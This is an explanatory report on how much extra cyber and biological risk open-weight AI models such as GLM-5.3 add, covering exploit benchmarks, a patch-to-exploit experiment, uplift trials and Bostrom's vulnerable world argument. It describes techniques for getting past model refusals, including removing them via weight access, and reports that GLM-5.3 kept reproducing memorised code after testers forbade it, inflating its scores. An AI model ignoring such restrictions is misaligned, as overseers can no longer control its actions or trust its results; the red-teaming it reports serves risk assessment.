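| Anthropic | Complete exploits on ExploitBench, every attempt | 12.2% | 13.7% (Mythos Preview) |
| CAISI | Points on ExploitBench, best of three attempts | 61.1% | 100% (best American score) |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Points on ExploitBench, one attempt | 52.1% | 32.6% (Opus 4.8) |
| Z.ai | Points on ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
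| CAISI | Score on ExploitGym, a separate test | 9.4% | 44.4% (best American score) |

GLM-5.3's scores are so much higher in three of the rows because points include partial credit for progress toward an exploit. The choice of closed model also matters. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model announced in April, while CAISI compared it with the best American models it had tested by September, so GLM-5.3 can equal the older model and still be well behind the newer ones. GLM-5.3 is also behind Mythos 5 in Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

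In the Japanese institute's first test, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16, below the older GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). When staff read the logs, they found that the model had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings in the software that passes the model its earlier reasoning and tool results, and its score rose to 8.34. GLM-5.3 then reached the highest level, control over what the target program does next, on eight tasks, compared with none for GLM-5.2 and one for Opus 4.8, though the institute apparently did not rerun Opus 4.8 with the new settings.

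A low score can therefore mean that the testers set the model up badly, and attackers can keep adjusting their own set-up until it works. Test results also go out of date quickly. On 2 October the same institute had reported that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. That conclusion was based on GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 had already been available for about five weeks.

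The institute's run through all 41 tasks would have cost only about $679 at Z.ai's prices, or roughly $85 for each of the eight that reached the highest level. But the flaws were already known, and published analyses or exploits for them may have been in the model's training data. The institute also ran V8 by itself, without the further protections of a real browser, such as a sandbox that keeps a web page's code from reaching the rest of the computer.

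A test by the security company Irregular more closely resembled a full break-in. GLM-5.3 had to plan and carry out attacks with several dependent stages in 13 simulated settings based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The model moved between machines inside the simulated networks and repaired its own programs when they failed.

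Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of GLM-5.3's successes at finding flaws that Irregular had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code that the model reconstructed from memory had contributed to the answer. A model that has memorized the original code can notice what the testers changed, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were in the program all along. In a separate test, the model repeatedly reproduced memorized code after Irregular had forbidden it to do so. A defender who gives such a model access to a live network can't rely on it to respect restrictions.

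Anthropic also ran two sessions on real browser flaws rather than planted ones. In one, GLM-5.3 worked for a day on a copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In the other session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and about $20 of computing at Z.ai's prices. Each result comes from a single session run by experts, so it shows what is possible but not how often it works.

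GLM-5.3's safeguards would not stop many attackers. The unmodified model refuses more than 90% of plainly harmful requests, but Fasano and colleagues tried three simple ways around the refusals in a simulated setting, 50 times each, and they worked 64%, 92% and 100% of the time. Even at 64%, three attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time, if the attempts were independent. The method that worked every time requires access to the model's weights. It cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing, and Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Other people had put modified versions of the model online within days of its release.

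None of the three worked on Claude, but Anthropic could try only one of them on it, because its service gives customers no way to attempt the others. Vonk, who usually argues for running models at home, points out that Anthropic profits from the conclusion that closed models are safer. He also notes that both Anthropic and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards off. The scores therefore compare what the models can do, and an ordinary customer of an American company would get less help than the American models gave in these tests.

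### Attacks built from published fixes

On 30 October, Epoch AI gave the clearest demonstration that an open-weight model can attack current software. The demonstration exploited the patch gap in Firefox. Mozilla develops the browser in public, so anyone can read a fix before the version containing it reaches users.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only the information that was public on the day of each Firefox release. The model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

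The whole project cost more than $100,000, or more than $16,000 for each of the six releases, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline copy of the environment. An attacker starting from nothing would face some of the same costs, but one with a narrower aim might spend much less. The cost per attack also falls with every new release.

The model had to do more than read the fixes. In one attempt it used a forthcoming fix to work out how to read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections kept it from the file. The model diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added further stages until the attack worked. The attacks on the most recent versions all combined a flaw revealed by a published fix with a second flaw that nobody had made public. Epoch AI told Mozilla about the unpublished flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in the release of 27 October,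 which should make similar attacks harder.

Even a well-organised defender such as Mozilla left users exposed for a time. Firefox now releases an update every week. If the next update is seven days away and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, users are exposed for about five days, or six and a half if the attacker needs only 12 hours. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and shortening the time they spend in test versions. Hiding fixes would be awkward for a project that develops its code in public, because outside volunteers could not review them before release.

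The same method failed against Chrome, on which Epoch AI spent about $100,000 more. Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a more capable model might succeed. They thought Kimi K3.1 Pro, due to become downloadable in early November, might be stronger at this kind of work.

None of the companies that ran GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI, including Z.ai, blocked the work, although hosting companies can monitor how customers use an open-weight model much as Anthropic and OpenAI can with their own models. The researchers described the work as a security exercise, but say their actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's. A stricter host could have refused, but an attacker could then have rented machines and run the weights privately.

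Epoch AI's experiment shows that a published fix can become a usable attack within two days, at a price many criminal groups can afford. It doesn't show how many groups have done this, and Epoch AI makes no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

### The flaws disclosed in October

In October, security teams disclosed so many critical flaws that people online called it "Black October". The two most serious were in PHP, which runs a large share of the world's websites. An attacker could use them to take control of the server hosting a site. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's account based on public statements, reports that several groups found the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's closed model.

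One of the flaws had been in PHP for 14 years. Someone noticed it in 2024, but nobody considered it significant. Dan Lorenc, whose team helped to test the repairs, heard on Friday 16 October that a problem in PHP was coming. That night his team found it independently, using a leading AI model and a very general instruction. Flaws are hard to keep secret during repairs because groups with similar tools can find the same ones, as happened here.

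The PHP Foundation planned to publish the fix on 21 October and warned users to prepare. The secrecy ended more than six hours before the planned time, and Lorenc decided to release his team's repaired versions early. According to Amazon, attackers had been using the flaw since 17 October. A closed model discovered the flaw, but Mowshowitz's account doesn't establish how the attackers learned of it or what tools they used.

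Some operators shut down their sites while they waited for the fix. The message board 4chan stopped accepting posts, and the bookmarking service Pinboard went offline. The Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old web pages, was attacked and briefly unavailable. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, said staff used Claude to write repairs for the archive's older versions of PHP, then tested the defences with simulated attacks by AI models running on the archive's own machines. Those local models were presumably open-weight, in which case the archive used a closed model for the repairs and open models for the simulated attacks on the same night.

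The episode supports the claim that AI makes old, neglected flaws dangerous. It is weak evidence about open release, because a ban on open weights would have left GPT-5.6 Sol on public sale, and the flaws would have been discovered in the same way if nobody had published GLM-5.3.

Other disclosures that month included flaws in GitLab, a service that many companies use to store their code. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals at the end of October after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, warns against reading much into the Binance case, because cryptocurrency companies were losing money to hackers long before capable AI. He links neither case to a particular model.

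### What officials and companies saw

The best public evidence that attackers were using open models comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. On 24 November it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to models. The resold access was probably mainly to closed models, since attackers can download open ones themselves. The centre did not say what share of the attacks used open models and what share used closed ones.

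The centre also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This fits Saxe's forecast from the summer. He expected privately run agents to help criminals with many stages of an attack at once, so that a few people could supervise many break-ins, and he did not predict any new type of weapon. The centre's point about prevention also fits his list of basic repairs that organisations neglect. Criminals exploit that neglect more often when attacks are cheaper.

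Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble*, in November, that Japan's privacy regulator had received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose more than sevenfold, from fewer than seven to about 52, before the PHP flaws were public. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figures don't separate open from closed models. They also count reports rather than attacks, so one break-in at a supplier would appear fifty times if fifty affected customers each filed a report.

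Google's threat intelligence group reported on 17 November that state-linked hackers and criminals were using AI more, including systems in which several agents divide up an intrusion. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that one such system had turned software flaws into working attacks against real targets without human help. The capability that Anthropic and Epoch AI measured in the laboratory has therefore been used in real attacks, but Google doesn't identify the model involved in its headline findings.

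On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*. The main points of the warning don't link the campaigns to open or closed models.

Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions a case more directly relevant to open release, in which attackers reportedly took over a cloud account and installed an open-weight model there. Hardware costs limit poorly funded criminals less if they can steal computing time.

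### A forecast and its revision

Nathan Lambert, who had dismissed the alarm over Mythos Preview in April, argued on 6 October that if Anthropic had accidentally released the model's weights that month, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but that the result would have looked like an acceleration of existing trouble. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which had reached the same level of skill and had been downloadable for over a month with little public sign of harm. He wrote that people who feared open weights had in effect made a testable prediction, and he expected it to prove wrong.

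He was responding to strong warnings. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic had written that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Mowshowitz had predicted that attackers would learn of previously unknown flaws in nearly all software, causing "chaos".

On 30 October, after the PHP disclosures, Lambert largely stood by his forecast but was nervous about it, and he reminded readers that he is not a security expert. He now thought "fine" was a poor word for a period in which the whole software industry would have to change how it works, at considerable cost. He gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted instability but not collapse. He still did not accept that the worst had come true. He argued that responders, though strained, were finding and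 fixing flaws, and that the trouble had mostly affected the people who run large digital services.

He also used Epoch AI's experiment to show why a working exploit doesn't automatically cause harm. The attacker still has to put up the malicious page, get people to visit it and use what it steals. This is a fair point about a single exploit, but it is less reassuring about a research-automating model, because an agent can also do many of the remaining steps. In Irregular's test, GLM-5.3 linked several stages of an attack, which suggests that it can already do some of these steps.

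A bigger problem with Lambert's original comparison is that defenders had a head start. GLM-5.3 came out in late August, almost five months after Mythos Preview. By then, selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview, a similar model, since April through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. If the weights had come out in April, attackers and defenders would have started together, so a quiet September can't show that April would have been quiet too. The head start did help defenders, though it may have been worth less than five full months, since maintainers had publicly fixed only a small share of the reported flaws.

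A month was also a short time to wait, because companies often take weeks or longer to discover a break-in and then more time to report it. By the time of the British report in late November, the picture for September had changed from little visible harm to a marked rise. This should count against Lambert's early reading more than the PHP flaws do, because a closed model found those flaws, whereas the British report named open models.

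Mowshowitz saw October as the start of what he had feared. He compared it to the Y2K bug, which did little damage because people had worked hard to prevent it. He thought things could have gone very badly if PHP's maintainers and thousands of system administrators had reacted more slowly. He writes that many people at a conference shortly before had predicted that the internet would become severely hostile within six to twelve months, and some worried about power and water supplies. That period has not ended, so neither side can yet claim to have won.

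The comparison with the year 2000 also shows why the two men can disagree about the same events. If little goes wrong, Lambert can conclude that society copes with such models, and Mowshowitz can conclude that defenders only just succeeded. To settle this, they would have to agree beforehand on a measure, such as how long hospitals lost access to their systems or how often attackers used a flaw before a fix was available. They also differ less about open release than it may seem. Lambert accepts that a leak of Mythos would have been bad, and Mowshowitz's main example in October involved a closed model.

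### Why the record cannot settle the argument

Nobody can directly measure the marginal risk of releasing GLM-5.3, because nobody can observe the autumn of 2026 without it. The rise in Britain began in September, just after the weights came out, as one would expect if the release mattered. But Kimi K3 had already been downloadable for weeks, GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, and criminals were buying stolen access to other models. Without GLM-5.3, some of the attackers who used it would have switched to one of these, while others would have found them too weak, too expensive or too closely watched. The extra harm comes from this second group and from any attackers GLM-5.3 made more effective, and no published figure separates them from the rest.

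Defenders' gains are even harder to see. When a break-in fails because someone has fixed the flaw, nobody reports it to a regulator, and a company that checks its own code with GLM-5.3 has little reason to announce it. Z.ai reported that the model had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, an average of about nine each, but the benefit depends on how many the maintainers confirmed and fixed in time. The Internet Archive's account of its night's work is valuable partly because such accounts are rare.

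A rise in the number of disclosed flaws can be a good or bad sign for security. Suppose the maintainers of a program usually publish 10 flaws a month and then publish 60. If defenders found the extra 50 and fixed them before anyone else noticed, users are safer than before. If attackers were already exploiting them, users were in danger until the fixes arrived. Lambert shows a steep rise in disclosed flaws and expects it to level off eventually. Until then, the rise could reflect either situation, and October seems to have included some of both.

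Reports of actual break-ins are better evidence because they measure harm directly. They would be more useful for judging the effects of open release if investigators regularly recorded which model the attacker used. A closed model's developer may have logs that show this, but when the model was downloaded, investigators depend on what the attacker leaves behind, such as the copy of the weights on a hijacked cloud account. Attacks with open models are therefore likely to be undercounted, and it is only weak evidence that attackers weren't using an open-weight model when most of the autumn's reports don't name one.

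## Does biology favour attackers more than software does?

Once someone has released a dangerous pathogen, biology favours attackers more than software does, because vaccines take months to reach people. Before release, biology is harder for attackers than software is, because they need materials, laboratory skill and time that models can't supply. In trials from 2025 and 2026, models helped untrained people a great deal with written biology tasks. The only large trial in a laboratory found no clear gain, but it was too small to rule one out.

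### From discovery to recovery

| Step | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A model can find a flaw and test it on a computer | A model can propose a design, but only a laboratory can show whether it works |
| Production | Copying an exploit or a fix costs almost nothing | An attacker has to grow a pathogen, and a defender has to manufacture doses |
| Deployment | Exploits and fixes both travel over the internet | A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, but health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time |
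| Recovery | Operators can disconnect machines and restore many of them from backups | Doctors can treat some patients, but nobody can reverse a death |

The attacker struggles mainly with the first two steps. A software agent can write an exploit, read the error message and try again within minutes. In a laboratory, one attempt can take weeks, and if it fails, the reason may be unclear.

An attacker may also have to buy DNA. Companies that make it to order often compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences, a check that has no real equivalent in software. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls DNA synthesis a critical control point, but notes that companies' practices vary widely and that machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench could bypass the check. Defenders can at least update screening programs as quickly as other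 software. When researchers found that the programs missed some AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins, they disclosed the weakness responsibly, and revised programs caught far more of these variants.

Defenders deploy fixes much more slowly in biology than in software. In October 2026, the PHP Foundation planned to publish its fix five days after one of the testers first heard of the problem, and operators could install it at once. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days, but Britain did not authorise the first vaccine to have completed large trials, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, until early December. By the end of 2021, only about half of the world's people had completed a first course of vaccination. A better model would have saved little of that time, since testing, manufacturing and delivery took nearly all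 of it.

Delay does more harm when the threat spreads by itself. If infections double every week and few people are immune, a vaccine that arrives four weeks sooner arrives when there are one-sixteenth as many new cases. Before a vaccine exists, governments can use tests, masks, isolation and existing drugs, but none of these removes the threat as completely as a good patch removes a software flaw.

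### OpenAI's attempt to make an open model dangerous

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, since anyone with the weights could do the same. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes a technically skilled attacker who has at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not train such a model from scratch. The researchers rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, which cut refusals almost to zero without making it less capable. Then they trained it further on biology and web search.

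The modified model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on three of four in-house biology tests and one point above it on the fourth. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the modified gpt-oss model did not reach that level. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

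Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other open-weight models the same harmful training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But they tested only the model's answers, not what a person could do with them in a laboratory. They also warn about the cumulative risk of successive releases.

That reassurance may not have lasted long. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as having High capability in biology. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months in biology, as they do in other fields, they would have reached ChatGPT Agent's level between November 2025 and March 2026.

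The cybersecurity half of the study shows how quickly such results go out of date. The modified gpt-oss completed none of five simulated network attacks without hints, and extra training barely helped. About a year later, GLM-5.3 could complete some of Irregular's simulated attacks, though the tests were different.

### From written answers to laboratory work

By early 2025, o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). Researchers then began to test whether untrained people could use that knowledge.

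AI models clearly can help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems that took up to 13 hours. People with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so people with more practice might gain more.

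Nearly 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models, most of which were closed and had safeguards. Some closed models have since become harder to misuse. UK AISI tested the biology safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get round the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get round the second's. UK AISI found no comparable progress for open-weight models.

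UK AISI also asked people without scientific training to write instructions for producing a virus in a laboratory. Those who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with those who used only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean about 54% of the model group did, or 2.7 times as many. The institute checked some AI-written instructions in a real laboratory and found them workable, but a trained scientist's success with good instructions doesn't show that a beginner could follow them.

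The best evidence on beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading closed models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off. Nobody taught participants the techniques they needed. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

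Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers estimated that, across all the tasks, models made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

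The participants' experience helps explain the gap between results on paper and results in the laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because video shows people what to do with their hands. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not easily spot these errors. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

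UK AISI found the opposite pattern in its own laboratory studies. Novices succeeded at hard tasks with a model's help, and those who used it more were more successful. But UK AISI published no numbers for those studies, and keener participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory pilots, which had only 8 and 10 participants. One found no benefit and the other found a slight trend in favour of AI.

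Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. Because so few did, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 650 novices for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

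### The open-weight models of 2026

The newest open-weight models outscore the median expert on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, compares Beam with 12 other open models. The 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61% on these questions, where 31% is enough to beat the median expert. Beam came first, but only one point separated the top five.

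The models differed much more in their safeguards than in their knowledge. The highest refusal rate on 398 high-risk requests was 77.1%, followed by Beam at 64.6% and gpt-oss at 61.3%. None of the other ten models refused more than 35.9%. These rates are for the models as published, before anyone has tried to remove the refusals.

Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and none did laboratory work. Nine of the Beam group and eight of the Kimi K3 group scored zero. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one person's score of 56 accounted for about 85% of the Kimi K3 total.

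The company concluded from this that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support such a firm conclusion, because it had only 20 people and no group without a model. If the worry is that a few unusual people will succeed, the single high score matters more than the median of zero, though that person might have done as well with a search engine. The comparison with Kimi K3 also measures only Beam's marginal risk, not the risk from all these models together.

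### Biological design tools

Some AI models predict what a protein or stretch of DNA will do, or propose new ones, and researchers use them to design medicines and vaccines. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, scientists used such models to predict which variants of the virus would escape immunity. Most of these tools don't take requests in words, so a developer can't train them to refuse harmful requests as it would a chatbot.

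Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 of these tools in 76 countries. The surveyors examined 57 of the most advanced and found that 82.5% had at least one open component. Of those they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open. They found no correlation between how useful a tool could be for misuse and how freely available it was, which suggests that developers seldom restrict access because of the danger.

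Researchers have used design models to write the complete genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, but as of September 2026 nobody had published a new human pathogen designed by AI and tested in a laboratory. A dangerous pathogen would have to reproduce in people, spread between them and survive their immune systems, and a new sequence guarantees none of these. Developers sometimes exclude sensitive data when they train design models, but others have partly restored the missing ability with further training.

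A research-automating model could make these tools usable by people who don't understand them. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of computer-based biology tasks for AI agents, the leading models matched or beat human experts. In one laboratory check, an OpenAI model wrote a program that made a robot assemble DNA correctly. If robots take over more of the manual work, attackers' lack of laboratory skill will protect the public less. For now, someone still has to obtain the robot, keep it supplied and notice when an experiment has gone wrong.

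Open tools also help defenders. Small laboratories can adapt them to a local disease or look for treatments without a company's permission, and public-health agencies can use them to improve pathogen detection. Chan and colleagues recognise these benefits but consider control over access the most important safeguard. They favour matching access to demonstrated need, so that vetted researchers can use the riskier tools.

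### Two readings of the evidence

Researchers who want limits on access argue that defence is slow and that an attacker needs to succeed only once. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) makes the second argument about software, but it is stronger for a contagious disease, because one release can start an epidemic.

On this view, a model can be dangerous even if it helps with only part of the work. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of writing a workable plan, a 10% chance of obtaining the materials and a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory. The overall chance is 1 in 2,000. If a model raises only the first figure, to 40%, the overall chance becomes 1 in 500.

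Critics reply that the stages aren't independent. Someone who needs a model to write the plan is probably worse than average at carrying it out. The trial by Hong and colleagues is consistent with this, since people with models got further through the early steps but didn't finish more often. Critics therefore see practical skill and control over materials as the main barriers, and fear that restricting open tools would slow the search for treatments while stopping few attacks. But according to a later analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, researchers overstate the skill barrier, and current closed models can accurately guide a user through making a live virus from purchased DNA.

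The two sides also disagree about whom to worry about. Most of the trials recruited novices, but people with some university training may gain more because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. No published laboratory trial appears to have measured how much models help trained biologists. An organised group with a laboratory already has much of what a novice lacks. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

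A larger laboratory trial could change minds on both sides if it tested a current open-weight model with its refusals removed, used a harmless stand-in for a pathogen, and included both novices and trained biologists. Critics of limits would have to reconsider if people with the model completed the whole process much more often than people without it, or if robots let beginners skip the difficult manual work. The case for limits would weaken if even trained people gained little and DNA companies' screening reliably caught AI-designed sequences. Much faster testing and manufacture of vaccines would also weaken it, because a successful attack would then do less damage.

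## Could one malicious or careless user cause a catastrophe?

Nobody has shown that one person could cause a catastrophe with any model available for download in 2026, and the accidents that AI companies reported that year did little lasting damage. But models are improving and more people are running them. If a harm can spread by itself, as an epidemic does, one person could cause a catastrophe, possibly by accident.

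### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one more through luck than care.

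Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" gives nuclear weapons as an example. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose anyone could instead have built one from glass, metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept this secret for long. To persuade colleagues not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, and others would have worked it out anyway. Governments might eventually have confiscated glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed.

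Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many people act out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

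Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today) or a drop of more than 50% in world economic output lasting over a decade. The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 came nowhere near this. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and an openly released research-automating model could contribute to each:

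| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's example | What an open research-automating model might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it because they think the benefits outweigh the risks | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | A team trains a model that passes every test but is dangerous |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | A small group designs and makes a pathogen that once needed a state laboratory |
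| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use a destructive technology | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | Rival states develop new weapons faster |
| 2b | Very many people each do a little damage because it pays | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Many developers each skip safety work to save money |

Whether a technology counts as type 1 depends on how easy it is to use relative to how much harm it does. Bostrom doubts that a small nuclear bomb would count if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one, because most cities would probably survive. A pathogen that might kill billions from a single release would count if the same five people could make it in a year. The biological evidence is therefore important, and so far it suggests that the need for materials and laboratory skill still stops most people.

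An accident counts as Type 0 only if the people involved would have gone ahead even with good coordination between them. If a laboratory suspects a danger but continues because it fears a rival, Bostrom classes the vulnerability as Type 2a. AI companies that say they would slow down if their competitors did are closer to Type 2a.

### A faster way to draw

A research-automating model could help many people draw from the urn faster, even if it is not a black ball itself. Bostrom suggests a more realistic urn, in which many people reach in at once and some balls are tied together, so one discovery brings others with it. A downloadable model would increase the number of people reaching in and speed up each person's search.

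Suppose one discovery in 10,000 is a black ball. If the world makes 100 discoveries a year, the first black ball will arrive after 100 years on average. If it makes 1,000 a year, the average falls to ten years. Protective discoveries would arrive sooner too, so the order of inventions might not change. But some defences take years to put in place after they are invented, because governments have to negotiate treaties and companies have to test vaccines and build factories. Speeding up all research equally would therefore leave less time for these defences. If the urn contains no black ball, faster research is mostly good.

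People with their own copies can also search in secret, because no company can see what they ask. Dangerous discoveries would be harder to keep secret too. Bostrom regards secrecy as a stopgap because others can make the same discovery independently. A model that does much of the research would help them make it sooner.

### Many users with a small chance each

Even if each user is very unlikely to cause a disaster, the risk from all of them together can be high. Suppose N people have a model, and each has the same independent chance q of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that none of them does is (1 − q)^N, which gives:

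chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − q)^N

| Each user's yearly chance (q) | 10,000 users | 100,000 users | 1,000,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The top row is alarming and the bottom row isn't, but nobody knows which is closer to the truth. No one has caused a disaster on this scale with AI, so there is no rate to measure. Even if a million people used a model for a year without a disaster, we could rule out only values of q above about 3 in a million at the usual 95% confidence level. If q were 3 in a million, the chance of a disaster the next year, with the same number of users, would still be about 95%.

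The formula also assigns every user the same risk. Almost no users want to cause a disaster, so most of the risk from malice comes from very few people. Suppose the whole 9.5% risk among the first 10,000 users comes from one person. If 990,000 more people download the model and all of them are harmless, the risk stays at 9.5%. Dangerous people also have a reason to look for a capable model early, so they may well be among the first 10,000.

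Users' chances of causing a disaster aren't independent, because all users face the same obstacles. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model is too weak for anyone to cause a disaster with it, and a 10% chance that it is strong enough to give each user a 1 in 10,000 chance. The average chance per user is still 1 in 100,000. But with a million users, the overall chance of a disaster is about 10%, compared with the near certainty in the table.

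If a new technology lets an ordinary person kill at least a million people, Bostrom thinks the most that person could kill may be about as likely to be one million as ten million, a hundred million or more. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is therefore uncertain by several factors of ten. Given this uncertainty, he concludes that halving the "apocalyptic residual" (the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves) would reduce the risk by only about 5% or 10%.

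Suppose the number of attackers needed to cause devastation is equally likely to fall within any of five factors of ten. Halving the number of attackers changes it by only 0.3 of a factor of ten, so the chance of devastation falls by about 6 percentage points. If attackers are a fixed share of users, halving or doubling the number of downloads would therefore have little effect on the risk. Cutting the number of users from a million to a hundred would have a much larger effect, because it is a reduction of four factors of ten.

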